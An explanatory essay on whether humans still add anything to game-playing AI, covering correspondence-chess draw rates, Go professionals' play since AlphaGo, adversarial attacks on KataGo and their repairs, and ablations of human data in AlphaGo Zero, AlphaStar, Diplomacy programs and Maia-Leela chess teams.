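Correspondence players can spend days or weeks on a move, which gives a person much more time to contribute. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines. SKSCR's *Hlavni zavery Kongresu ICCF 2025* (2025), a Czech summary of the federation's 2025 congress, lists a rule that rated tournaments must allow computers, so both sides in a rated game can be centaurs. Some officials discussed a separate rated division without engines, but according to ICCF's *Report of the Rules Director*, the idea did not win majority support in the rules committee.

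As engines improved, draws became the usual result. The figures below come from CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, except the last row, which comes from Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025).

| World championship final | Years | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–53 | 25.9% |
| 11th | 1981–87 | 41.0% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 54.4% |
| 21st | 2005–08 | 68.6% |
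| 24th | 2009–12 | 74.3% |
| 27th | 2011–14 | 88.2% |
| 28th | 2013–17 | 85.3% |
| 29th | 2015–18 | 90.4% |
| 30th | 2017–19 | 93.4% |
| 31st | 2019–22 | 89.0% |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 87.5% |
| 33rd | 2022–25 | 92.6% |

Even these percentages overstate how often players outplayed their opponents. Jon Edwards of the United States won the 32nd final with two wins and 14 draws. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), one of his wins came from an opponent's apparent clerical error, and the other from a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Apart from such cases, the tournament had one decisive game in 120.

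The only ten wins in the 33rd final went to the opponents of Aleksandr Dronov, a former champion who died during the tournament. Every other game was drawn, and ten players shared the title. By August 2026, players had finished 54% of the games in the 34th final, all of them draws, according to the *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026).

Edwards (2023) believes that people could still find winning ideas until a few years ago. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* gives two examples of novelties, which are moves new to a known position. In one game, a 2014 opening book gave only castling, which the engines of the time also favoured. Castling left White a pawn ahead, but Black could hold the endgame by blocking the dark squares. Edwards moved a rook instead and reached an endgame he could win. The engines couldn't search far enough ahead to detect the difference.

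In the other game, from 2017, he played a bishop move that at first seems to lose a piece. He calls the idea human-inspired and computer-confirmed. A month after the game ended, the former world champion Viswanathan Anand reached the same position and chose a different move.

In the second game, a person proposed an idea that the engine had passed over, and the engine then helped to check it. A bad proposal would have wasted only analysis time. But a champion picked these examples from his own wins. He doesn't count the ideas that failed, or report how long an engine would have needed to find the two that worked. He also admits that he found serious errors in almost all of his older games when he checked them with newer engines.

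According to Edwards, engines that use neural networks, such as Leela and Stockfish 16, have closed off most of these opportunities. He thinks the main remaining hope is slow manoeuvring behind fixed pawns, where a plan can take dozens of moves. In the 32nd final, he tried to force one of Sergey Osipov's pawns down the board in stages. By his count, forcing it to the first square he wanted took 37 moves. The next stage would have needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which allows either side to claim a draw. He chose another plan, but the game still ended in a draw.

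Differences in hardware may have mattered more than differences between players. Edwards (2023), in *Human Champion of Computer Chess*, attributes the Russian team's poor result in a correspondence Olympiad mainly to sanctions that kept its players from getting powerful computers. But three of the ten players who shared the 33rd world title were Russian, so weaker hardware, if they had it, did not stop them from drawing games.

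### Two explanations for the draws

People may no longer add anything to the engines, or they may still help but chess ends in a draw so easily that the results don't show it. Games between centaurs can't show which is true, because both sides include a person. If each player improved their engine by the same amount, the results would still be even.

Human ideas could also matter when nearly all games were draws. Edwards played his bishop novelty in 2017, while the 29th world final was under way, and more than 90% of the games in that final were draws. The draw rate had already reached 88% in the final that ended in 2014, so the neural-network engines that Edwards blames for the scarcity of human ideas can't explain most of the rise in draws.

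Matches between engines also produce few decisive results, which suggests that the game itself leads to draws. The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) therefore starts its games from risky, unbalanced openings. If draws from the normal starting position can hide differences between engines, they can hide a human contribution too. If perfect play leads to a draw, no improvement could win games against an opponent who already plays well enough. *The future of chess* (2023) raised the question of whether perfect play does lead to a draw, which was unsettled at the time.

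Even a real improvement would be hard to detect. Suppose that a centaur beats an equally equipped engine in 2 games out of 100, loses 1 and draws the other 97. An 80% chance of detecting that advantage at the usual 5% significance level would require more than 2,000 games, while a typical world final has 136.

People might still add variety without improving the results. In the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (Uski, 2023), Uri Blass guessed that players were drawing with moves that Stockfish would not suggest but would not rate as mistakes. If he is right, choosing randomly among equally rated moves might produce similar variety.

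The better evidence that people now add little comes from Regan and colleagues' ratings, in which the centaurs' lead had disappeared by 2013, and from Edwards, a champion with little reason to play down his own contribution. Neither rules out a small benefit from people in the positions that engines handle worst.

The ICCF has begun looking for ways to make differences between players show in the results again. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, puts the draw rate in many tournaments at around 98% and describes a 13-player trial of a scoring system that distinguishes between kinds of draw. A player who draws with extra material gets three points and the opponent gets one, an even draw gives each player two, and a win is worth five. More games would then separate the players, but the players would also have a different goal.

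In another trial, players start from unbalanced positions that TCEC selected. Bokar (2025), in *Exciting New ICCF & TCEC Collaboration*, says the aim is to make games more engaging and diverse. The organisers create that variety by choosing the openings, before the centaurs play a move. ICCF's *Unbalanced Openings Test Tournament 1 Section B* (2025) lists seven players and 42 games, two for each pair, all still in progress in November 2025. Harvey Williamson, one of the seven, predicted in the thread *ICCF tries to value draws* (Uski, 2025) that 99% of the games would not be draws.

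So many decisive games could be as uninformative as so many draws, because if an opening always wins for White, two opponents who each play it once as White will win one game each. The most useful openings are close to the border between a draw and a win, where a slightly better player can save a game that a slightly worse one would lose. Even then, the trial will only compare centaurs with other centaurs. To measure what the people add, the organisers would also have to enter the same engines without human partners, on the same hardware and with the same thinking time.

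## Go since AlphaGo

Some chess players have used engines as partners during games. Professional Go players train with programs but compete without them, so their game records show how people play after learning from a much stronger program. Some Go programs have also learned from positions that people gave them, which lets us ask whether the human input led a program to anything it would otherwise have missed.

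In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. A player captures a group of connected stones by filling the last empty point next to it. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, in March 2016. Players could not use AlphaGo themselves, but during 2017 they got strong programs they could run at home.

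### What professionals learned

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. They scored each move using KataGo, a free program that plays far better than any human. For each position, KataGo chose a move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the professional's. The quality score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the professional's gives 49%, the professional's move scores 97.

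Shin and colleagues measured each game's novelty by finding the first move that produced a sequence no earlier game contained, then subtracting that move's number from 60. A game whose sequence first becomes new at move 8 scores 52.

The quality of human play changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. The average gain was about 0.6 percentage points a move. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so the gains add up to about 18 percentage points a game. Players also began to depart from previously recorded games earlier, although the growing number of recorded games should make them depart later.

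The novel moves improved most. Before 2016 they were 0.61 points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards they were only 0.09 points worse. We would expect this if players could test an idea on a program at home before trying it in a tournament, but we can't tell from the scores whether the player or the program had the idea.

Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves. They removed the human moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, and found that the rest had still improved. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, although by move 21 about 99% of games had reached a sequence not found in the record of earlier games. Replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line had improved too. To check whether copying explained the rise in novelty, the researchers added 600,000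 moves from games between AI players to the record, dated just before the change, so that a copied sequence would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

These tests make it unlikely that memorising KataGo's first choices explains everything. They are weaker evidence of where the new ideas came from. A player could have memorised another program's choice, or a move that KataGo ranked second. The added moves would fill only about 10,000 openings of 60 moves, and professionals could have studied many others. KataGo may also overrate players who train with it, much as a chess engine may overrate the moves of related engines.

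### Newer moves but fewer kinds

Professionals used to choose from a large stock of standard corner sequences, called joseki, that players had worked out over centuries. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tracked the first eight moves in a corner through 52,507 professional games from 2003 to 2021. The four most common sequences made up 8–13% of the total before 2017, but as much as 37% afterward. One sequence that had been almost unknown became the most popular and soon accounted for 18.7% of the total.

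Choi and colleagues also found that the sum of the squared shares, a standard measure of concentration, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05. The inverse of this sum gives the equivalent number of equally common corner sequences, which fell from about 200 to 20. The strongest players converged most. In 2021 the ten most common sequences made up 66.8% of those that the top tenth of players began and 52.6% of those that the bottom tenth began.

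This convergence is compatible with the rise in novelty. If every player replaces the old sequences with the same new one, each game at first departs early from previously recorded games, even as the new games become more alike. The convergence seems to be strongest where players can prepare. *PGD* (2022), a study of many professional games, found that agreement with AI's preferred moves rose steeply after 2016 in the first 50 moves and much less later in the game.

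AI looks less important in a longer record of games. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analysed the first two moves of 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024. After the Second World War, variety peaked in the early 1980s and reached its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo's win. It rose moderately when AI programs arrived. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but within a few years the pace of change had returned to its level before AlphaGo.

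Beheim links the earlier decline to the merging of many small communities of players into a few large ones, where a good idea can quickly displace its rivals. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) concludes that blaming AI for convergence requires separating the effect of the programs from the effect of the networks that spread their advice.

The timing still suggests that the programs narrowed the range of corner sequences. Choi and colleagues found that concentration was stable for about 15 years before 2017, even though the internet was already connecting players during that time. The two studies also measure different things, since professionals can begin games in as many ways as before while using fewer corner sequences.

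The middle of the game has changed too, although again the change began before AlphaGo. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how much the fights on a board depend on one another. They added a stone at a random empty point, recorded how KataGo's forecast of who would own each area shifted, and repeated this many times. They counted areas as linked if their forecasts shifted together. Their measure is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, which is high when many areas are strongly linked at once.

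In professional games from 1980 to 2026, this figure was roughly level until 2007, began to rise after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled above its old level. Cerioli and colleagues note that the rise began soon after the first fairly strong search programs appeared, but the timing doesn't rule out a cause unrelated to computers. A high figure also doesn't mean good play, since random moves scored highest for most of the game.

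Beheim also observes that programs that taught themselves Go settled on many of the openings that people already played. Ordinary human openings would therefore add little to such a program's search. The human contributions that programmers have found useful are mostly strange positions that a program seldom reaches by itself.

### Human positions in self-play

KataGo learns by playing games against itself (self-play). During these games, a neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search looks ahead from those suggestions. Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the winner. AlphaGo Zero had already learned this way without human games, starting from random play, according to Google DeepMind (2026).

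If the network gives a good move a very low probability, the search rarely examines it, so the network gets little evidence that the move is good. If both sides avoid a type of position, the program gets almost no training on it.

One gap involved the "flying dagger", a very complicated corner sequence named after the Chinese professional Mi Yuting. KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets* describes an attempt to improve the program's handling of it. The developer, David Wu, took 5–10% of the training data from human and other external sources. Some games began from positions in these sources. In others, Wu marked a surprising move that might be good, and the search had to examine it more deeply than usual. The program still played all the games itself, so people influenced which positions and moves it examined without supplying the evaluations.

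The new networks were not necessarily stronger than the old ones, and some may have been slightly weaker in games against them. Wu suggested that part of their training had gone to shapes that seldom came up in those games. He hoped they would do better against other opponents but had not yet tested this.

Matches against a network's earlier versions are a poor test of this kind of help, because knowing how to play the flying dagger wins no games if neither network enters it. The result does show that added variety has a drawback, since a network that learns more kinds of position may play the common ones slightly worse. Wu did not report results for a network trained with the same share of random positions, so we can't tell how much the human choice of positions mattered.

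The flying dagger came up again in July 2026, when the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jinseo, played three games against KataGo. He started each with two extra stones, worth about 18 points. In Lantz's *go lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse says that another strong program, FineArt, wins about 90% of its games against professionals who receive this handicap. Shin lost the first game and won the other two.

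In the second game Shin Jinseo played the flying dagger, which filled a whole corner and left less of the board to fight over. According to Morse, KataGo played as if the fight would be very difficult for its opponent, but Shin had memorised the correct replies by studying with KataGo. The program had already explored the sequence, and Shin's contribution was to see that it would be useful against this opponent, with this lead. Centaurs in the 2014 Freestyle Battle had also gained from choosing openings to suit an opponent. The handicap makes the match useless for comparing strength, and KataGo also played without some of its settings for handicap games.

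### Problem 120

The strongest case for human exploration in Go may be the 120th problem in *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713. Many players consider it the hardest Go problem ever composed. Black moves first from a crowded position, and the task is to find the score if both sides play perfectly. Some early choices affect the result a hundred moves later. People had spent years on the problem and written books about it, while the Go programs of the time missed many of the key moves.

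In 2019 Wu trained KataGo on the problem for a week on 28 GPUs and described the result on the blog of the trading firm Jane Street. He started with the strongest existing network and divided the training games roughly as follows.

| Where the game started | Share of games |
|---|---|
| An ordinary empty board | 30% |
| The problem's opening position | 12% |
| Positions from human solutions and some of KataGo's own early lines | 58% |

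KataGo received the positions without any information about which moves people thought best. Wu also adjusted the points given to one side in each game so that KataGo's estimate was close to even. Otherwise it could have won many games without finding the exact best score.

During the week, the line KataGo rated best kept changing among known variations. It settled on the "guzumi", one of the strangest moves in the human solution, only in the last few days. By the end, its analysis matched most of the surprising tactics that people had found and appeared to refute a few human side variations. It also produced three new moves along the main line. The best human solution had Black winning by 3 points, but with the new moves KataGo estimated that White would win by 2 points, or at least by 1.

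The claim that the program found moves people had missed is well supported, since the new moves were in no human solution and early human analysis seemed to confirm them. It is uncertain whether the program needed the human lines to lead it to the region where it found those moves. Wu asked how well a program would do if it trained only from the problem's opening position, whether it would get stuck, and how much longer it would take. He had used the human lines partly because he wanted KataGo to be able to analyse them and partly because he didn't know whether it could learn the problem at all.

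KataGo's rediscovery of the guzumi is also weaker evidence than it seems. The move was part of the main human line, so some training games probably started from positions after it had been played. KataGo could then have learned that those positions were good before it learned to choose the move.

KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes a larger network that a volunteer trained for close to a year, until 2022. It credits later progress on the problem to this and related networks, together with extensive analysis by Thomas Redecker and other people, but does not separate the networks' contribution from the people's.

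### Finding a blind spot

Another program, rather than a person, found the most famous weakness in a Go program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and, when looking ahead, used KataGo's own network to predict the replies. They gave the attacker random initial settings, partly to encourage exploration.

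The first attacker beat KataGo only when KataGo used little or no search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers blocked this tactic with a simple rule and trained a second attacker, which got KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

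Training this second attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. It won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a measure of how much the program searches before each move. At 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour a move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. More search by the same program therefore reduced its losses but did not stop it from losing most games.

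Yet the attacker was a bad Go player and lost to human amateurs, who could see that the ring was in danger. The amateurs, though weaker than KataGo, judged these positions correctly where it did not, as the theory of useful partners requires. But a team that followed whichever partner was more confident would still have lost, because KataGo rated its chance of winning as almost certain.

KataGo's long self-play training had not removed the weakness, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited it in the three years that people had been playing and studying with the program. Here a second program with a different goal explored better than either more self-play or many human users. But people set that goal, and they pushed the training towards the second trick by blocking the first.

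Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the attacker's method by studying its games. Without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo player on a public server. He won even after giving the program nine extra stones, a handicap that would let a human professional beat anyone. The attacker did poorly against two other strong programs, winning only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Pelrine beat Leela Zero too, and other people made the method work against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The attacker was at a disadvantage against these two programs because it still predicted KataGo's replies, but the human players needed no retraining to adapt.

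### Repairs from people and from machines

In December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's training games to start from hand-written positions based on the ring attack. As Wu added other versions of the attack that online players had found, the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023, even when KataGo searched very little.

New attackers soon succeeded again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, continued the work against later networks.

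| Attack | KataGo network | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ring | 2022, before the repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| Retrained ring | May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Retrained ring | December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| "Gift" | December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Larger ring | May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

In the new gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. A rule against repeating an earlier position then stops it from recapturing, which brings a dead enemy group back to life. Training the attack took 6% as much computing as training the network it beat, though the attack worked less well when KataGo searched more. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the latest ring attack to KataGo's training, but the larger ring attack still won more than half its games against the May network.

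The hand-written positions taught KataGo to handle those examples and close variants, but not the general idea. People see all the variants as much alike and find them about equally easy to defend against. A person who adds a few examples to the training conveys only some of what they understand.

Tseng and colleagues also tried a repair that needed no human positions. They trained KataGo against an attacker, retrained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of KataGo's games were against the latest attacker. The final version of KataGo beat all the earlier attackers, but the attacker from the last round won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train that version, won 81% at 512 visits.

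So variety from people and from a machine opponent failed in a similar way. This evidence isn't enough to rank them, because the machine attackers took up a far larger share of the training games. Changing the type of neural network didn't remove the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause, since a program may have little reason to explore when its only opponent is an equally strong copy that reasons the same way.

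People had more trouble copying some of the later attacks. *Positional adversarial training*, a page of annotated games from the same researchers, reports that Pelrine got the gift attack to work only when KataGo played with a single visit, and that several human attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. One of the retrained ring attacks took him more than 20 attempts, but the larger ring worked on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

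Players still send in positions that KataGo misreads, usually complicated fights over whether a group can survive, and its developers train it on them. In his interview with Lantz, Morse says that the well-known ring attack no longer works, but he expects that many other weaknesses exist and that most will be harder for people to understand. He also says that Shin Jinseo, when commenting on his own games, sometimes rejects KataGo's recommended move as a mistake. Morse doesn't say how often a deeper search confirms Shin's judgment.

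## Game programs with and without a human component

A researcher can train a game program twice, once with human games and once without, and see which version plays better. This is called an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to measure what it contributed. Several teams have removed human games from a program's training, and one team has given a chess program a human-like partner and measured what the partner added.

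### Go without human games

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely from self-play, with a network of the same design trained to predict the moves in a large collection of human games. The human-trained network was stronger at first and stayed better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

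The program therefore learned more from self-play than from imitation. The comparison doesn't show whether human games would have helped as a starting point, because the human-trained network never went on to play against itself. AlphaGo Master began by imitating people and then trained by self-play, with the same type of network and search as AlphaGo Zero. It beat top professionals 60–0 online. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million of its own games, beat Master 89–11. Master also used hand-designed inputs, so we can't attribute the whole margin to the human games. But if human games had led the program to strong ideas that self-play never reaches, we would expect Master to have won many more than 11 of the 100 games.

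AlphaGo Zero used randomness to explore during training. At the start of each search, it mixed random noise into the network's move probabilities, giving the noise a weight of 25%. If the network gave a move a probability of zero and the noise gave it 20%, the move would start the search at 5%. The search could therefore try any legal move and still reject the bad ones. For the first 30 moves of each training game, the program also chose its move partly at random.

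AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn about ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board and that people learn early. Silver and colleagues estimated that doing without human games added a few hours in total to the program's training.

### Human build orders in StarCraft

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies in real time. A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions, and at each step a player can choose from roughly 10²⁶. Each player sees only part of what the other is doing.

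*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes how Google DeepMind trained AlphaStar to play the game. The researchers used 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22% in three ways. First, AlphaStar learned to imitate the players. Then, while it improved by playing against versions of itself, the training penalized it whenever its choices drifted away from those of the imitating version. Finally, the researchers recorded each human player's build order, meaning the first 20 buildings and units the player made. During training they drew build orders at random and sometimes rewarded AlphaStar for following them.

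The human build orders kept AlphaStar from settling on one strategy too early. Suppose a program has learned to win with ground troops. Building an air force takes a long and exact series of steps, which random deviations almost never produce in full. A program that has just built its first aircraft will also use them badly and lose, so training on wins and losses alone pushes it back to ground troops before it learns what aircraft can do. A reward for following a human build order encourages the program to keep building aircraft until it learns to win with them.

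The ablation used simplified training, with one map and one type of army. From the third row on, each row of the table adds something to the row above it.

| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then training by play | 1,020 |
| Plus a penalty for drifting from human play | 1,400 |
| Plus rewards for following human build orders and similar statistics | 1,540 |

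On this scale, a player that does nothing rates 0 and the easiest opponent built into the game rates 418. Training by play without human games reached only 149, far below that opponent. It reached 1,020 when it started from imitation, so the human starting point added about 870 points. However, training by play improved on imitation alone by only 84 points. The two methods that kept human strategies in use throughout training added another 520.

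These figures are for a fixed amount of training, and a longer run without human games might have performed better. Vinyals and colleagues also report no version that followed build orders from a source other than human games, such as random but workable ones. The ablation therefore shows that AlphaStar needed something to keep its strategies varied, but it is weaker evidence that the variety had to come from people.

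Other programs also supplied some variety. AlphaStar's rating rose from 1,540 to 1,824 when the researchers added agents trained only to find weaknesses in it or in the whole group of agents. But the researchers periodically reset these agents to the version that imitated people, so this variety also depended partly on human games. The fully trained AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players.

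### Human conventions in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Players write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time. A unit usually needs support from another unit, which can belong to a different player, to take a defended place, so a player who never cooperates rarely does well. In the "no-press" version, which most of the research uses, players can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

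Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA without any human games. They first tried it on a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, with the same map and rules. DORA played 26 games against top players of this version and took 78% of the points, after a correction for luck.

A player can have more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders in a single turn, so this success depended on finding good ones to consider. DORA's neural network proposed candidates, and the researchers tested two ways of adding more. Adding random legal orders raised the program's rating from 927 to 956, a gain barely larger than the uncertainty in the figures. Taking good sets of orders and randomly changing those of a few neighbouring units raised it to 1,023. The program needed no human games to achieve this.

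With seven players, DORA did badly. Seven equal players would average 14.3% of the points each, but one DORA averaged 11% against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program that had learned from human games. One SearchBot averaged 1.1% against six DORAs. Each program did better when most of the other players were copies of it. The same was true when the researchers trained DORA a second time from a different random start. One DORA from either run scored only 3% to 8% against six from the other.

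Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to the need to coordinate. When two units attack a place together, one has to move and the other has to support that exact move. It may not matter which unit does which, just as it doesn't matter which side of the road a country drives on, but a player who has learned the opposite habit from everyone else will fail.

The next program, Diplodocus, used human games to learn the habits of human players. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, began with a network that imitates people and gives each possible move *a* a probability τ(*a*). Their search then looks for moves with a high expected score *Q*(*a*), but charges a penalty for departing from the human probabilities. The size of the penalty depends on a number λ. After enough rounds of calculation, the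 probability of choosing a move is proportional to

τ(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ)

Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, but B's expected score is 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. With λ at 0.1, the search chooses B 12% of the time, close to the human rate. With λ at 0.01, it chooses B 45% of the time, and with λ at 0.001, it almost always chooses B. An earlier paper, *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), found that a search with λ at 0.1 predicted human moves as accurately as plain imitation and scored much higher.

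Diplodocus predicts the other players' moves using a mixture of λ values, some of which keep the predicted moves close to ordinary human play. It chooses its own moves with a very low λ, 0.0001, on every turn except the first. The human games therefore mainly help it predict its opponents, and it is fairly free to choose moves that people would not. On the first turn it uses 0.01, which makes its openings more varied and more like people's.

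The researchers compared programs that used the same type of neural network but different amounts of human input. Each program played against a mixed group of other programs. Some also played in a 200-game tournament, where each game had one program and six people.

| Program | Human component | Score against programs | Score against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |
| DNVI | Starts from human games | 15% | |
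| DNVI-NPU | Also considers only human-like moves in training | 20% | |
| BRBot | Trains against imitations of people | 18% | 23% |
| Diplodocus-High | Search stays close to human play in training | 28% | 27% |

Starting from human games made a large difference in StarCraft but helped little in Diplomacy, where keeping the program close to human play throughout training helped much more. Diplodocus-High ranked first among the 43 people and programs that played at least five games, while DORA came 32nd. Each tournament score has an uncertainty of about four percentage points, so Diplodocus may not be better than BRBot or the best human players, but its lead over DORA is too large to attribute to luck. Three expert players who judged the tournament games without knowing which program was which all chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and as the one they would most like to work with.

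### Why Go needed people less

In a two-player game where one player wins what the other loses, a strategy that holds up against the best possible reply holds up against every reply, so a program that finds one doesn't need to know how people play. This guarantee disappears when several players have to cooperate. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that self-play alone might then produce a program that does badly with people, even with unlimited computing power. DORA is good evidence for this explanation, because the map and rules were the same in both versions of Diplomacy and it had trouble only with the seven-player version.

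StarCraft has two players, so AlphaStar must have needed human games for another reason. In Go, a program knows exactly what position each move produces and can look ahead from there. If noise leads it to consider an odd move, it can often use search to check immediately whether the move is good. AlphaStar had no such search, and an odd strategy in StarCraft may need thousands of correct actions before it wins a game. The large number of possible moves in StarCraft doesn't by itself make human games necessary, since DORA handled a number as large in two-player Diplomacy without them. The delay before a new strategy produces wins was probably the larger obstacle.

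Human games may eventually become unnecessary in StarCraft, where they supplied strategies that a better method of exploring, or much more computing, might find. In Diplomacy, they supplied information about how people play, which a program will keep needing if it plays with people. That information wouldn't help it in a game among programs with other habits. One program that started from human games played far better than SearchBot in games against SearchBots, but it averaged only 3.2% of the points against six DORAs.

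A program that trains without human games may still have had human help with its search. To make exploring less difficult, the team that built a successful program for Dota 2, another video game, had experts design rewards for useful intermediate steps.

### A human-like partner in chess

Researchers can also use human games to train a partner for a program instead of the program itself. Shoresh and Loewenstein did this in their simulated chess teams, aiming to reproduce something like the centaurs of the freestyle tournaments under controlled conditions.

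The human-like player was Maia, introduced in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and two co-authors, 2020). Maia is a set of nine neural networks, each trained on online games between players of about the same rating, from 1100 to 1900. Each network predicts the move a person at that level would most likely play, without looking ahead. A weakened chess engine is a poor substitute, since the strongest version of Stockfish predicted even weak players' moves better than its weakened versions did. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) found that the best of three Maia networks predicted 51% of human moves on average, compared with 45% for the best version of Leela and 40% for the best version of Stockfish.

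Leela is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, the chess-playing relative of AlphaGo Zero, and it learned entirely from self-play. Shoresh and Loewenstein used the 1900-rated Maia and at first chose a version of Leela of similar strength, also without any search. The team played as follows:

1. Maia and Leela each propose a move.
2. If they propose the same move, the team plays it.
3. If they disagree, a selector chooses between the two moves.
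4. The opponent, Stockfish, replies, and the team starts again from the new position.

They tested each selector over 1,000 games, playing each of 500 openings from both sides. A win counted as 1 point and a draw as 0.5.

| Player or selector | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.3515 |
| Maia alone | 0.3995 |
| Random choice | Between the two |
| Expert, shallow search | 0.4775 |
| Expert, best result | 0.501 |
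| Trained selector | 0.5435 |
| Oracle | 0.799 |

The expert, a newer version of Stockfish, evaluated both moves and chose the one it preferred. With its help the team beat both of its members, so the members were complementary. A much stronger expert was hardly better at choosing moves than a weak one. The strongest would have scored 0.942 playing alone, but the team never scored above 0.501 with it choosing the moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that it judged each move as though an expert would play the rest of the game. A sharp attacking move that is best for a player who can find the difficult follow-up may be a mistake for a team that can't.

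To train the selector, the researchers took each position in a training game where Maia and Leela disagreed and played the game on from both moves, with the current selector making the remaining choices. They then trained the next selector to prefer the player whose move had led to the better result. The selector's input was the position without the proposed moves, so it had to learn which positions suited which player.

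The selector's choices didn't follow a simple rule. It favoured Maia somewhat later in the game, around move 25 on average against move 20 for Leela, and when the opponent had fewer pieces left, but all such differences were small. A simpler selector that could use only a weighted sum of these features ended up choosing the same player every time. Someone running such a team by a rule of thumb, such as trusting the human in the endgame, would probably gain nothing.

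Shoresh and Loewenstein then kept Maia unchanged and paired it with three successively stronger Leelas, against correspondingly stronger opponents. With the first Leela, the expert and the trained selector still improved on Leela alone, the expert by more. With the two stronger Leelas, only the oracle did. When Maia and Leela disagreed, the oracle rarely chose Maia's move, which suggests that a small number of decisions accounted for most of the benefit. As the arithmetic of selection showed, a selector looking for a few good moves among many bad ones can cancel the benefit with very few mistakes.

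The equal team's gain was also small compared with what more machine search could provide. Going from 0.3995 to 0.5435 is worth about 100 rating points, whereas *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) reports that AlphaZero's network plays about 1,000 points worse without search. Letting Leela look ahead would very likely have helped far more than giving it a partner and a selector. Shoresh and Loewenstein left search out to keep the comparison simple, and they weren't asking whether search or teaming was the better use of computing power.

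The experiment also didn't include a second self-play program in Maia's place, so it shows that a different partner helped, but not whether it mattered that the difference came from human games.

### What Maia leaves out

Maia is a behavioural clone, a program trained to copy what people do. It gives the move that people of a certain strength would most often play, so it leaves out the unusual idea that one player in fifty would have. That idea may be the most valuable thing a person can add to a search for new options. Maia also mispredicts about half of all human moves.

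A clone of this kind also often copies people playing in a hurry, because its training games came from online players who often had only a few minutes for the whole game. Maia doesn't calculate, and it can't check a hunch with an engine and drop it when the engine finds a refutation. It has no information about the opponent's weaknesses, and knowing these seems to have been the centaurs' main advantage in the 2014 Freestyle Battle. The people in those teams also did the selecting and decided what the engines should analyse, whereas in the simulation another program did the selecting and nobody directed the analysis.

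For these reasons, a real player might contribute more than Maia, but in some ways they might contribute less. People get tired, make mistakes with the software, and may insist on a bad idea because it is their own, whereas the selector can overrule Maia without resistance. Shoresh and Loewenstein checked that Maia still had several known human habits when it played in a team, such as favoring captures and checks, but they did not test teams with real people.

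### Why the oracle's score is out of reach

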